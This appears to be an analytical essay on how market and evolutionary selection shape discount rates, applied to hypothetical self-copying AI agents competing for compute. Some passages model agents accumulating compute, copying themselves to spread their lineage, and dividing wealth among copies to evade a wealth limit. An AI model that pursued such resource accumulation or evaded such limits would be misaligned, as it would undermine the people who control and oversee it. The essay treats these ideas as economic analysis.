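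According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), if a single investor has the rule that makes its share of wealth grow fastest, it eventually owns everything, and prices then reflect its beliefs alone. An investor has such a rule if it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and bets according to the true probabilities. Someone with logarithmic utility, accurate beliefs and a high enough discount factor would choose to behave this way. Such an investor mostly fits Hanson's description of patient, risk-averse Bayesians.

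Being rational does not guarantee that an investor will keep up with others. In the example, a more risk-averse rational investor might put only 55% on the event, and its savings would grow by 1.5% a period. An investor that put 60% on the event out of habit would outgrow it if both saved the same fraction.

Selection acts on what investors do, not on why they save. An agent that reinvests everything because a developer programmed it to does as well as one that does so because it cares about the distant future. Thrifty agents might therefore take over without having low pure time preference.

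### Two savers

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, show that a saver with logarithmic utility saves a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount factor and consumes the rest. Consider two such savers with the same beliefs, one with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other with 0.95. They buy the same bets, so luck affects them equally. If the patient one starts with 1% of their combined wealth, the ratio of its wealth to the other's after $t$ periods is

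$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^t .$$

The ratio grows by about 4.2% a period and reaches one when $t = \ln 99 / \ln(0.99/0.95)$, which is about 111 periods. If total wealth stays constant, the return on savings has to replace exactly what the two consume, so it falls as the patient saver takes over:

| Period | Patient saver's share of wealth | Return on savings per period |
|---|---|---|
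| 0 | 1% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 7% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 38% | 3.6% |
| 111 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 150 | 83% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 97% | 1.1% |

At first, the impatient saver's wealth shrinks by only 0.04% a period, because it owns almost everything and a return of 5.2% replaces nearly all that it consumes. By period 200, its wealth is shrinking by about 4% a period. The patient saver initially consumes only a fifth as much as an impatient saver that starts with the same wealth. After 39 periods, it has become so much richer than that saver that it consumes more.

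A saver with a discount factor of 0.99 would lose in turn to one with 0.999, which would need about 508 periods to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half. A saver with 0.9999 would need about 5,100 periods to make the same gain against one with 0.999. The basic case for extreme patience is that any saver that discounts the future loses to one that discounts it less, though more slowly as the discount rates approach zero.

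However, this process can only select the most patient saver already present. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition between firms to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

### When patience or accuracy fails to win

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who plan their consumption over an endless future. They considered Pareto optimal allocations, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Complete markets, where traders can bet on every event at every date, produce such allocations. Blume and Easley proved that if the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives under these allocations, and attitudes to risk don't matter.

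When two traders have the same beliefs, their consumption $c_1$ and $c_2$ must satisfy

$$\frac{u_2'(c_2)}{u_1'(c_1)} = \kappa \left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right)^t ,$$

where $u'$ is the value to a trader of a little more consumption, $\beta$ is its discount factor, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on their starting wealth. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the right-hand side increases about 900 million times over 500 periods. The patient trader can never consume more than the whole economy produces, so $u_1'$ can't fall to zero. Instead $u_2'$ has to become enormous, which happens only if the impatient trader consumes almost nothing. The argument works for any utility function under which the first scrap of consumption is immensely valuable. The cautious investor that lost out in the earlier example can survive here, because it can make up for cautious bets by saving more.

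If beliefs differ too, each trader has a survival index,

$$\ln \beta - \sum_j \rho_j \ln \frac{\rho_j}{\hat\rho_j} ,$$

where $\hat\rho_j$ is the probability that the trader assigns to event $j$. The sum measures how far its beliefs are from the truth, and is zero if they are exactly right. Traders whose index is below the highest one vanish.

Patience can therefore make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, but a saver with a discount factor of 0.99 believes the probability is 0.6. Its index is −0.030. A saver with a discount factor of 0.95 and accurate beliefs has an index of −0.051, so it loses. Prices then settle at the mistaken belief and stay there. The patient saver can be wrong by up to about 14 percentage points and still win. If it believed the probability was 0.7, its index would be −0.097 and the accurate saver would win.

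Traders that learn from experience also learn at different speeds, and those with more unknown quantities to estimate fall behind. But this disadvantage grows only with the logarithm of time, while the disadvantage of a lower discount factor grows by the same amount every period. So a patient trader that learns slowly eventually overtakes an impatient one that learns quickly, provided it does learn the truth.

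In a growing economy, the shape of the utility function matters again. Let $\gamma$ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a trader gets richer, with $\gamma = 1$ for logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley show that growth at a rate $g$ adds $(1-\gamma)g$ to the index. If all beliefs are accurate, the winner is the trader that will go on saving for the lowest return, and the return that a trader demands is

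$$r = p + \gamma g ,$$

where $p$ is its pure time preference. With growth of 10% a period, an agent with no pure time preference and $\gamma = 2$ demands a return of 20%. An agent with logarithmic utility and pure time preference of 5% demands only 15%, so it takes over although it cares less about the future. The first agent expects to be much richer later and sees little reason to save for that time. When an economy doubles every month, this effect is worth 69 percentage points a month, far more than any plausible difference in patience.

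If traders all have the same $\gamma$, growth doesn't affect which of them wins. Among savers with logarithmic utility, the most patient still takes over. Anyone who forecasts extreme patience in a fast-growing software economy has to assume either that agents have the same $\gamma$ or that selection acts on $\gamma$ as well as $p$.

Neither accuracy nor patience is a reliable advantage in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable. Blume and Easley (2008) give an example with two investors who can buy only one asset, which doubles their money every period. One of them knows this, while the other believes that it triples their money. Both have the same discount factor and a utility function that makes them save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate investor saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths, so the ratio of the optimist's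 wealth to the accurate investor's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate investor has less than 3% of the total after nine periods.

Being somewhat more patient would not help the accurate investor. Both investors have a discount factor of about 0.35. If the accurate investor had 0.40 and returns stayed the same, it would save 32% of its wealth, which is still less than the optimist saves. It needs a way to bet against the optimist. If it could sell bets that pay only when the asset triples in value, it would win and the optimist would vanish. Blume and Easley also report work by Beker and Chattopadhyay on a market with only money and one risky asset, in which a trader with correct beliefs and little impatience can be driven out.

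Agents that trade compute may face similar gaps. An agent that overestimates what new hardware will earn will reinvest more than its rivals. Unless someone offers contracts on those earnings, more accurate agents can't profit from its mistake.

### Why the model may fit software better than people

Unlike people, the traders in these models live forever and never change their discount factors. If each period in the two-saver example lasts a year, the patient saver needs 111 years to reach half of the wealth, and by then the money belongs to the saver's heirs, who may be less patient. Blume and Easley (2008) caution that their models are economic, not biological, and that markets have no clear counterpart to genetic inheritance.

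A software agent that does not age has no fixed lifespan to cut its saving short. If something deletes it, an exact copy could take over its wealth and go on saving at the same rate.

A software agent that saves by acquiring compute can also use it to run copies of itself, whereas a rich person can't directly turn savings into more adults who share their tastes. In an economy of 10,000 servers that each run one agent, the patient lineage in the example would start with 100 servers and own 5,000 by period 111, enough to run half of all the agents. Selection for wealth would then also spread the lineage's time preference through the population, as long as its ownership of that compute was secure.

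For such agents, consumption means using compute for something other than increasing future earnings, such as working on a problem they care about. A lineage with a discount factor of 0.999 spends a thousandth of its wealth this way each period. The agents that come to own most of the compute would be those that had put off consumption.

### What can stop the patient

An agent may have an owner who takes its profits. Blume and Easley (2007) describe Dutta and Radner's study of firms whose owners decide how much of the earnings to reinvest and how much to withdraw. A firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its owners' dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever.

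Smaller withdrawals matter too. If an owner takes 4% of the patient saver's savings each period, the saver keeps 0.99 × 0.96, or 95.04%, of its wealth, barely more than the 95% the less patient saver keeps. The patient saver then needs about 10,900 periods to reach half of the total wealth, instead of 111. If the owner takes 5%, the patient saver loses to the less patient one. An AI company that spends what its agents earn could prevent them from accumulating wealth, however patient they are.

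A tax can also limit the most patient saver's share of wealth if it falls mainly on those who save the most. If everyone pays the same percentage on savings, all savers' wealth shrinks in proportion, and the most patient saver's share grows as fast as before. A steep tax on holdings above a tenth of all wealth would stop a single patient saver at about that level. But an agent that copies itself cheaply could divide its wealth among twenty copies, each below the limit, and their combined share could keep growing.

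Theft and expropriation are harder to escape. If the patient saver has a 4% chance each period of losing everything it owns, its chance of lasting 111 periods is about 1%. If it spread its savings over many accounts with independent risks, it would instead lose a steady 4% a period, and would stay about level with the impatient saver if the impatient saver lost nothing. Compute that an agent has already used can't be stolen, so insecurity hurts savers most. Levine and colleagues' patient farmers had a related problem, because sheriffs demanded more from them.

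Some spending also makes an agent more productive. Suppose a third agent spends 4% of its wealth each period on repairs and better software, which raises the return on the remaining 96% by a factor of 1.05. Its wealth is multiplied by 0.96 × 1.05, or 1.008, each period, compared with 0.99 for the patient saver, before counting the return that both receive. The third agent grows faster even though it appears to save less, because its spending is a form of investment. Selection favours agents that put resources where they grow fastest, and these may not be the agents with the largest savings.

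### Improving before copying

An animal's body is its main investment while it is growing. Chu and colleagues model an organism that divides its energy between maintaining itself, growing and reproducing, where a larger body brings in more energy. Under fairly general conditions, the organism should first grow without reproducing, and then reproduce without growing. Until it matures, it should discount energy at the rate

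$$\frac{R}{c} + \frac{\dot c}{c} ,$$

where $c$ is the energy it costs to grow by one unit, $\dot c$ is how fast that cost is rising, and $R$ is the extra energy per unit of time that the added unit brings in. The first term is the return on growth. Neither the death rate nor the population growth rate appears.

An animal that matures in week ten, for example, might choose between a meal in week three and one in week five. If it dies in week four, it misses the later meal, but the earlier one would not have led to any offspring either. Waiting also doesn't postpone any births, because they all come after week ten. The animal loses only two weeks of compounded growth by waiting. Once it is mature, the usual rule applies again, and it discounts at the death rate plus the population growth rate, adjusted for changes in the resources it needs to reproduce.

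An agent that can use compute either to improve itself or to copy itself is in a similar position. Suppose self-improvement initially returns 40% a week and the return halves every four weeks, while the compute needed to improve stays constant. In a population that discounts later copies at 9.5% a week, the agent should improve itself for about eight weeks, until the return has fallen to 9.5%, and then start copying. At first it should give up a unit of compute only for about 1.4 units a week later, but by week eight it should accept about 1.1. A new agent may therefore seem much more impatient for compute than an established one, although both have the same pure time preference.

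Chu and colleagues predict that an animal's discount rate falls as it grows up and rises again in old age, when death becomes more likely and reproduction more demanding. In an agent that does not age, the rate would fall early on but not rise again.

The comparison works better for hardware than for software. Animals can't give their offspring a fully grown body, but an agent can copy improved weights with almost no resources. One member of a lineage could spend eight weeks improving the software while the others copied themselves, and then all of them could switch to the better version. Each copy needs its own hardware, so an agent that builds up its stock of machines before copying is more like a growing animal.

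Chu and colleagues also point out that if individuals could borrow and lend freely at every age, they would all discount at the market interest rate. Young animals can't borrow, but gifts from older relatives partly make up for this. An established agent that discounts compute at 9.5% a week could likewise benefit its lineage by giving some to a new copy that earns 40% with it. With enough lending or giving, new and established agents would discount at the same rate.

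### Human evidence from falling interest rates

Hansson and Stuart concluded that selection favours the golden rule of saving, the rate that gives every generation the highest steady consumption. They also concluded that people who followed it would discount at the long-run population growth rate. Collins (2013) notes in *Natural selection and saving* that people in developed Western countries save far less than the golden rule rate.

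Interest rates are indirect evidence of whether people have become more patient. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, cite estimates that the global real interest rate fell from 11 or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3% today, and argue that selection explains most of the fall. Economic growth was close to zero until about 1800, so by the equation $r = p + g$, a falling interest rate before then suggests that pure time preference was falling too.

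The model has 10,000 dynasties with different discount factors. Each dynasty chooses how much to consume, how many children to have and how much land to own. Children are a form of saving, so patient dynasties have more of them, and the children inherit their parents' patience. A dynasty's share of the population changes in proportion to its discount factor raised to the power $t$, as the wealth shares did in the two-saver example. In the model, wealth and population thus grow together, as they would in an economy of agents that save compute and copy themselves.

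Stefanski and Trew based the spread of discount factors on modern experiments and surveys, and ran the model from 1300 to 2000 in steps of 25 years. The interest rate fell by nine percentage points in the model, compared with nearly eleven in the data. In a version with a single dynasty, where selection can't act, it fell by less than two points. They also tried versions with economic growth and rising life expectancy. Selection accounted for between about half and slightly more than all of the fall, depending on the version and on how they measured the fall. In the published paper, Stefanski and Trew (2024) call selection alone the key to the decline.

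These results show that selection could have caused the fall, but not that it did. Stefanski and Trew had no data on patience in 1300, so they used their model to infer its distribution then from the modern one. The link between patience and family size rests on a few studies in Bangladesh, India and Germany, and their own analysis of the German data relies on self-reported patience. They assumed that children inherit their parents' patience exactly. Adding random variation speeds up selection in the model, because the occasional more patient child founds a growing branch of the dynasty. Selection would be slower if children tended strongly toward average patience, a case Stefanski and Trew left for later work.

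Even taken at face value, the model supports a trend toward patience, not extreme patience. Its equations require an upper limit on the discount factor, which Stefanski and Trew set at 0.573 per generation. A population made up entirely of the most patient dynasty would therefore still discount the future at about 2.2% a year.

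## Do the two predictions conflict?

Selection among savers favours pure time preference close to zero, while selection among agents that copy themselves favours discounting later copies at the growth rate. An agent that faced both kinds of selection could satisfy both, because the first rate applies to utility and the second to copies. A formula that economists use for interest rates converts one rate into the other.

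### The Ramsey formula

The formula is the one for the return that a saver demands, and it goes back to the work of Frank Ramsey in 1928:

$$r = p + \gamma g ,$$

where $p$ is pure time preference, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\gamma$ is the curvature of utility (how quickly extra consumption loses its value). To derive it, suppose an agent gives up one unit of consumption and invests it for a time $t$, so that it ends up with $e^{rt}$ units. Pure time preference multiplies the value of utility at that date by $e^{-pt}$. The agent is also richer by then, so each unit adds only $e^{-\gamma g t}$ times as much utility as a unit would add today. The investment breaks even when these three factors multiply to one, which gives the formula.

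The UK Treasury uses this formula to decide how much weight to give the later benefits of public projects. In *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the Treasury calls the $\gamma g$ term the wealth effect, because people who expect to be richer will gain less from an extra pound. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, list the current values as 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 for curvature and 2% for growth, plus 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Pure time preference is therefore only a seventh of the total 3.5% rate. Some views of social welfare require it to be zero, but an official who held one of them would still discount later benefits at 3%.

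With no pure time preference and logarithmic utility ($\gamma = 1$), the formula reduces to $r = g$. If the agent's consumption doubles every thirty days, it wants two units in thirty days for each unit it gives up now, although it cares equally about its utility on both dates. Without pure time preference, $r$ equals $g$ only if $\gamma = 1$. Freeman and Groom put the likely range of $\gamma$ for people in the UK at 1 to 1.5, and at 1.5 the agent would want about 2.8 units. Logarithmic utility is a natural assumption here because Blume and Easley's most successful investors behave as if they had it.

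### Share of the population and number of copies

The same conversion applies to copies. In a population of 1,000 agents, one more copy is about 0.1% of the total. If the population doubles in thirty days, one copy will then be about 0.05%. An agent that cares equally about its share on both dates will therefore need two copies on day thirty to make up for giving up one today. It discounts copies at the population's growth rate but does not discount shares.

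Tannira and Bettencourt group this kind of discounting with inflation because in both cases the standard that determines a reward's value changes over time. If prices are rising by 3% a year, a lender who wants 103 dollars next year for 100 today is not discounting purchasing power.

An agent might instead have logarithmic utility over its share. If it has $n$ copies in a population of $N$, then

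$$\ln\frac{n}{N} = \ln n - \ln N .$$

A small lineage has little effect on $N$, so it makes the same choices as an agent with logarithmic utility over its own number of copies. The lineage discounts copies at its own growth rate, which equals the population's as long as its share of the population stays constant.

*Population growth in discrete time* (2023) does the conversion another way, by dividing every birth and survival rate by the population's growth factor $\rho$. This turns a growing population into one of constant size in which everyone has an extra death probability of $1 - 1/\rho$ per period. At 10% growth a week, an agent's share therefore shrinks as fast as if the population were constant in size and one in eleven agents died each week.

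Biologists call an individual's expected contribution to the future gene pool its reproductive value. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) gives the example of a sterile worker in an insect colony, whose reproductive value is zero. When no type has an advantage, an individual's reproductive value is proportional to the chance that a new mutation arising in it eventually takes over the population. Identical agents all have the same reproductive value, so the expected share of the distant future population descended from each agent is 0.1% if there are 1,000 agents now and 0.05% if there are 2,000.

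An agent that is patient about shares focuses on this eventual share. Suppose it can make one copy now or 2.1 copies on day thirty. If it waits, it gives up 0.1% of the population for thirty days, but then its share is 0.005 percentage points larger for good. The gain takes another 600 days to make up for the loss, so an agent that weighs all dates equally should wait if it expects the population to last longer than that. An agent that discounted shares at 1% a day would copy now, because it would value the later share at only 78% of the earlier one.

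### Hanson's two claims

Hanson made both claims within two hours on 15 April 1997. In his opening message, he wrote that selection favours "minimal time-discount (i.e. maximal patience)". Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, asked whether this meant a boringly stable future with low growth and low interest. Hanson replied that he had not said that, and that interest rates "should track growth rates, which should be as high as possible".

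He did not explain in the reply how the two claims fit together, but they are consistent under the Ramsey formula. If the surviving agents have logarithmic utility and almost no pure time preference, the interest rate is almost equal to the growth rate, however high that is. Later that evening, Hanson compared the growth he had in mind to grey goo, an imagined swarm of tiny machines that turn everything they reach into more of themselves.

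In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, Hanson (2003) again forecast that evolution would produce descendants who do "not discount future consumption". This is true of units of consumption only if the economy isn't growing.

### Von Neumann's growth model

Hanson also said that growth should be as high as possible. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann showed why the interest rate equals the growth rate at that maximum. In his model, people produce goods from other goods using a fixed list of processes, and doubling the inputs of a process doubles its output. Labour and natural resources are unlimited. People consume only what they need to keep working and reinvest everything else.

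Suppose process $i$ uses up $a_{ij}$ units of good $j$ and produces $b_{ij}$ units one period later. If $x_i$ is how intensively people use the process and $y_j$ is the price of the good, the model requires

$$(1+g)\sum_i a_{ij}x_i \le \sum_i b_{ij}x_i, \qquad (1+r)\sum_j a_{ij}y_j \ge \sum_j b_{ij}y_j .$$

The condition on the left means the economy can't use more of any good than it has produced. Any good left over has a price of zero. The condition on the right means no process earns more than the interest on its inputs, and people don't use a process that earns less. The total value of everything the economy produces must therefore equal both $(1+g)$ and $(1+r)$ times the cost of the inputs, so the growth rate equals the interest rate.

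A made-up economy has two goods, servers and kits of parts. Each week a running server produces one kit and loses 40% of itself to wear, and each kit becomes 0.55 of a server. If the economy starts with 110 servers and 100 kits, a week later it has the equivalent of 121 servers (66 left from the old ones and 55 built from kits) and 110 kits, so both goods have grown by 10%. A server costs as much as two kits. An investor who buys a server has 0.6 of a server and one kit a week later, together worth 2.2 kits. An investor who buys a kit has 0.55 of a server a week later, worth 1.1 kits. Both earn 10%, the same as the growth rate.

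If the interest rate were 5%, anyone could profit by borrowing to buy servers, and competition for loans would push the rate up to 10%. Above 10%, nobody could afford to borrow. Von Neumann proved in general that the highest growth rate the technology allows equals the lowest interest rate at which no process makes a profit.

Morishima (1960), in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*, added consumption to the model. *Von Neumann System with Consumption* derives the result for owners who consume a fraction $c$ of their profits:

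$$r = \frac{g}{1-c} .$$

If the owners of our servers consumed a fifth of their profits, the interest rate would still be 10% a week, but the economy would grow by only 8%. The two rates are equal only when $c$ is zero.

Greater patience brings an economy closer to that point. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a saver with logarithmic utility whose investments earn a constant return. If the return is 10% a week, the saver's wealth grows by 4.5% a week with a weekly discount factor of 0.95, by 8.9% with 0.99, and by 9.9% with 0.999. The technology sets the interest rate here, so patience raises growth towards it. In the earlier example of two savers, total wealth was constant, and patience instead lowered the interest rate towards the growth rate, which was zero.

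An agent that cares only about some distant date would behave in almost the same way. Suppose it wants as many kits as possible in week 200 and can store them safely. It should keep turning kits into servers until about three weeks before the end, then start to stockpile. Economists call this the turnpike property, because a driver on a long trip spends most of it on the motorway, wherever the trip ends. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) traces early observations of it to Ramsey and von Neumann.

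### Three test cases

We can test the reconciliation by comparing two agents in a population that doubles every thirty days, or grows 2.3% a day, and in which no agents are deleted. The fixed-rate agent always discounts copies at 2.3% a day. The share-maximising agent chooses whatever gives it the largest share of the population in the distant future. Every copy they receive comes with a server to run on.

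An operator offers to store either agent for 300 days and then run 500 copies of it. The population doubles ten times in that period, so an agent that kept running would become 1,024 agents on average. Both agents refuse, but would accept any offer above 1,024 copies.

An agent that did not discount copies at all would accept an offer of only two copies and end up with about a five-hundredth of the share it could have had. An agent that minded only how long the wait felt would do the same, because it would experience nothing in storage.

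Tannira and Bettencourt describe a similar choice for the owner of a mine. Ore left in the ground doesn't grow or perish, so the owner should leave it there only if the profit from selling it rises at least as fast as the discount rate. A stored agent doesn't multiply or die either, and the reward for storing it has to double every thirty days to be worth accepting.

Suppose everyone knows that the supply of compute, and with it the population, will stop growing on day 90. An agent can make one copy now or receive twenty on day 180. The fixed-rate agent counts six doublings over the 180 days, so it wants at least 64 copies and refuses to wait. The share-maximising agent knows that a copy made now will become eight agents by day 90 and still be eight on day 180, so it waits and ends up with two and a half times as many agents.

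When growth varies, the right discount is the sum of the growth rates over the whole delay, which comes to the number of times the population will have multiplied. The two agents therefore agree about any offer that arrives before the boom ends and disagree about all later ones:

| Day on which the copies arrive | Copies the fixed-rate agent wants | Copies the share-maximising agent wants |
|---|---|---|
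| 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 8 | 8 |
| 120 | 16 | 8 |
| 180 | 64 | 8 |
| 360 | 4,096 | 8 |

The fixed-rate agent can also be too patient. Suppose the population doubles every 360 days until day 30 and every 30 days after that, and everyone knows this in advance. An agent that discounts at the current rate would give up one copy now for three on day 180, because at that rate the population would grow by a factor of only 1.4 by then. It will actually grow by a factor of about 34, so the share-maximising agent copies itself at once.

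Governments face the same problem. The 2% growth figure in the Treasury's formula is an average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom consider it out of date. They recommend 1.5%, with a review of the discount rate at least every five years, or sooner if growth forecasts change materially.

Selection doesn't favour either rule while growth is steady, because both lead to the same choices. Agents that evolved during a long boom might follow either one. Nobody could tell which from their behaviour until they faced a delay that ran past the end of the boom.

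An agent can use a server to build a data centre that takes 120 days and returns twenty servers. The population multiplies by sixteen in that time, so the investment returns more than the growth rate and both agents make it. An agent that also had a pure time preference of 0.5% a day would want 29 servers in return, so it would turn the investment down. Its lineage would fall behind by a factor of 1.25 every 120 days, or nearly two a year.

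The two agents start to disagree once the investment becomes common. As more lineages build data centres, the population's growth rate rises to 2.5% a day, enough to multiply it by twenty every 120 days. The fixed-rate agent would still accept an offer of seventeen servers, but the share-maximising agent would now refuse it. Building a data centre no longer gives anyone an advantage, because its return equals the new growth rate. Agents that still copy themselves in the old way become a shrinking share of the population, just as loss-making processes fall out of use in von Neumann's economy.

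Both agents invested because of the return, not because they liked long projects. *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* argues that investments that tie up money should attract people with low discount rates more than others only if these investments pay significantly more, which they don't seem to do in practice. An agent may not have to wait for the whole project. Von Neumann treated long processes as a series of short ones, with half-finished products as goods with their own prices. If agents could trade unfinished data centres, the builder could sell one on day 60 for about 4.5 servers per server invested, and someone else could finish it.

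So in a growing population, an extremely patient agent reinvests as fast as possible. It should wait only when the reward for waiting will grow faster than the population. If it leaves its compute idle for a month while everyone else's doubles, its share of the total halves. The same would happen if it used up half its compute on the first day and reinvested the rest.

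## Failures that strike many copies at once

In the examples so far, agents were either not deleted or mostly deleted separately. But identical copies share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on all of them. Copies that rent hardware from the same provider all stop if that provider goes out of business. When a developer withdraws a model, every agent running on it stops, whatever that agent has done.

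### How shared risk slows growth

Robson and Samuelson begin with a simplified population. Each agent that survives its only period makes $x$ copies and then ends. In a good period, which has probability $p$, a fraction $S_1$ of the agents survive. In a bad period only $S_2$ do. After $t$ periods, $n$ of them good, the population has multiplied by $(S_1x)^n (S_2x)^{t-n}$. In the long run the share of good periods approaches $p$, so the growth rate approaches

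$$p \ln(S_1 x) + (1-p)\ln(S_2 x).$$

The growth rate is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two growth factors. If the average fraction of agents survived every period, the growth rate would be the logarithm of the arithmetic mean, which is higher.

Suppose $x$ is 1.25, and each month either all agents survive or only 60% do, with equal chances. Average survival is 80%, and if exactly 80% survived every month, the population would stay constant. Under the shared risk, the population changes by a factor of 1.25 in a good month and 0.75 in a bad one. One good month and one bad month together leave about 94% of the original population, and fifty of each leave about 4%. The average population across all possible histories stays constant, but only because the population becomes very large in the few histories with unusually many good months.

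*Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) gives an extreme example in which everyone has two children or everyone has none, with equal chances. Only one such population in 1,024 lasts ten generations, and it is then 1,024 times its original size. So the expected size never changes, but extinction is eventually certain, as it is with any fixed chance of total loss. A lineage with a 1% monthly chance of losing every copy has about a 30% chance of lasting ten years and about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting a hundred.

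### What happens to the discount rate

In Robson and Samuelson's full model, agents can copy themselves at several ages. Let $\tilde S$ be the fraction of agents that survive a particular month, which is the same for every age but varies from month to month, and let $S$ be its average. If $\varphi$ is the growth factor the population would have with survival fixed at $S$, its actual growth factor $\lambda$ satisfies

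$$\ln\lambda = \ln\varphi + E[\ln\tilde S] - \ln S ,$$

where $E$ denotes an average over months. Selection still favours the discount rate $\ln\Phi = \ln\varphi - \ln S$, the same as for independent risks. Combining the equations gives

$$\ln\Phi = \ln\lambda + E[-\ln\tilde S] .$$

The last term is larger than $-\ln S$, the death rate that corresponds to average survival. The discount rate therefore exceeds the growth rate plus the expected death rate.

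Robson and Samuelson prove that shared risk lowers growth and leaves the discount rate unchanged, though their summary of this result could give the impression that shared risk makes agents more impatient. The discount rate ends up above the sum of growth and expected deaths because that sum falls.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a fault deletes 90% of all agents, nothing else deletes any, and the population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. A crash comes once every hundred months on average, so the population has to grow tenfold between crashes. That takes growth of $\ln 10 / 100$, or 2.3% a month, which is the discount rate that selection favours. The expected death rate is only 1% of 90%, or 0.9% a month, so adding it to the long-run growth rate of zero would give too low a discount rate.

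An agent might be able to make either one copy now or, if it is still running in twenty months, 1.4 copies on average. Without a crash, the early copy becomes 1.58 agents by then, so copying now is better. A crash deletes 90% of the early copy's descendants, but it also gives the waiting agent a 90% chance of deletion. The averages fall to 0.158 agents from copying now and 0.14 from waiting, so copying now is still better. An agent that discounted at 0.9% a month would wait for anything above 1.2 copies, so it would make the wrong choice here.

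Whether shared risk appears to increase impatience depends on which populations we compare:

| Population | Copying rate | Long-run growth | Expected death rate | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared crashes | 2.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Independent deletions, same copying rate | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Independent deletions, slower copying | 0.9% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

For agents that copy themselves at a given rate, sharing the risk only slows population growth. Among populations of constant long-run size, those with shared crashes are more impatient because they have to copy themselves faster to last. Robson and Samuelson offer this as an explanation for human impatience. Present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year, but the human population barely grew over most of our history, which suggests that sudden collapses interrupted long periods of growth.

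Sudden, severe losses matter most. All the risks below delete an average of 0.9% of agents a month:

| Monthly risk | Discount rate at zero long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Each agent separately, 0.9% | 0.90% |
| 10% chance of losing 9% of agents | 0.94% |
| 1% chance of losing 90% | 2.3% |
| 0.91% chance of losing 99% | 4.2% |
| 0.90% chance of losing 99.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.9% chance of losing all | No copying rate prevents extinction |

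*On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, by Robatto and Szentes (2017), distinguishes fluctuations in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly shrink a population. If only the rates fluctuate and they don't depend on age, shared risk slows growth no more than independent risk does. This is compatible with the table, because losing 90% of agents steadily over a month corresponds to a continuous death rate of 230% a month, and 1% of that is 2.3%. Averaging continuous rates therefore gives the right discount rate. The mistake is to average the fractions deleted, which is easy to do when a single command deletes 90% of the agents in a second.

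The 2.3% discount rate also depends on slow recovery from crashes. Suppose running agents have secure tenure on a fixed stock of compute, and survivors of a crash refill it within days. The early copy's surviving descendants then multiply tenfold almost at once, which makes up for the crash. A waiting agent that survives still gets only the copies it was promised, and they join a population that is already full. The crash no longer cancels out of the comparison between copying early and waiting, so the discount rate is 0.9% a month after all. Human populations took generations to recover, but software could recover quickly, so Robson and Samuelson's gap may be smaller for AI agents than for people. If new copies can displace running agents, the discount rate depends on the copying rate however fast the population recovers.

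### Risks that differ by age

A drought might kill mainly the old in one year and mainly the young in another. Robson and Samuelson find that the discount rate can then vary with age. If the age-specific shocks are small and similar in size, but not perfectly correlated, the rate falls as an individual gets older. It is also somewhat lower than when shocks strike all ages alike, though still above population growth plus expected mortality. This pattern is fragile, since the discount rate rises with age in another version where only newborns face the shared risk and that risk varies with the parent's age.

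This part of the theory does not apply to a non-ageing agent, because a shock strikes new and old copies alike and the agent's discount rate stays constant. A fault that disabled only agents with more than a year of stored memories would be an exception, but agents with that fault would count as ageing here because their risk of failure would rise with age.

### One copy, one lineage or every lineage

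A disk failure that ends one copy hardly matters to a lineage of a hundred thousand copies. Many such failures add up to a steady loss, which affects a lineage's success relative to others only if its rate of loss differs from theirs.

At the other extreme, a power failure might delete 90% of the agents in every lineage. A lineage with 30% of the population before the failure would still have 30% afterwards. A shock that deletes every agent ends the competition between lineages. But if a shock deletes the same fraction of each lineage and some of each survives, it gives none of them an advantage, however severe it is.

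By contrast, a flaw in one lineage's weights can reduce that lineage's share of the population. If two lineages have half a million agents each and the flaw deletes 90% of one of them, its share falls from 50% to 9%. When all lineages face such risks equally, luck determines which is ahead at any time, but none has a long-run advantage. A lineage that cut its monthly chance of such a loss from 1% to 0.5% would grow 1.15 percentage points a month faster than the rest. It would still discount its own later copies at the same rate, because the flaw threatens its waiting agents and its early copies alike. Shocks to single lineages therefore select for security more directly than for patience.

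The same time preference could also exist in many lineages with unrelated code. If there are a thousand such lineages, about ten crash in a typical month, and the number of agents with that time preference falls by a fairly steady 0.9%. The time preference then spreads as if the agents faced independent risks, even though copies within each lineage share a risk.

Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, show that random variation in reproductive rates can even speed up a population's growth if offspring inherit their parents' rate and each family draws its own. In their main example, individuals have a 10% chance of reproducing at 5% a year and otherwise don't reproduce, so the average rate is 0.5%. If everyone draws a new rate once a century and offspring keep their parents' rate until then, the population grows by about 2.8% a year, because the lucky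 families multiply. Heller and Robson conclude that correlation in rates between parents and offspring helps growth, but correlation among members of the same generation harms it.

For AI agents, a lucky lineage might be one whose code happens to suit the available hardware. But the calculation assumes a very large population with many independent families. Heller and Robson found that letting the members of a family redraw their luck together made no difference in an infinite population but could change the growth of a finite one. Models from a few developers may form too few independent families for the luck to average out.

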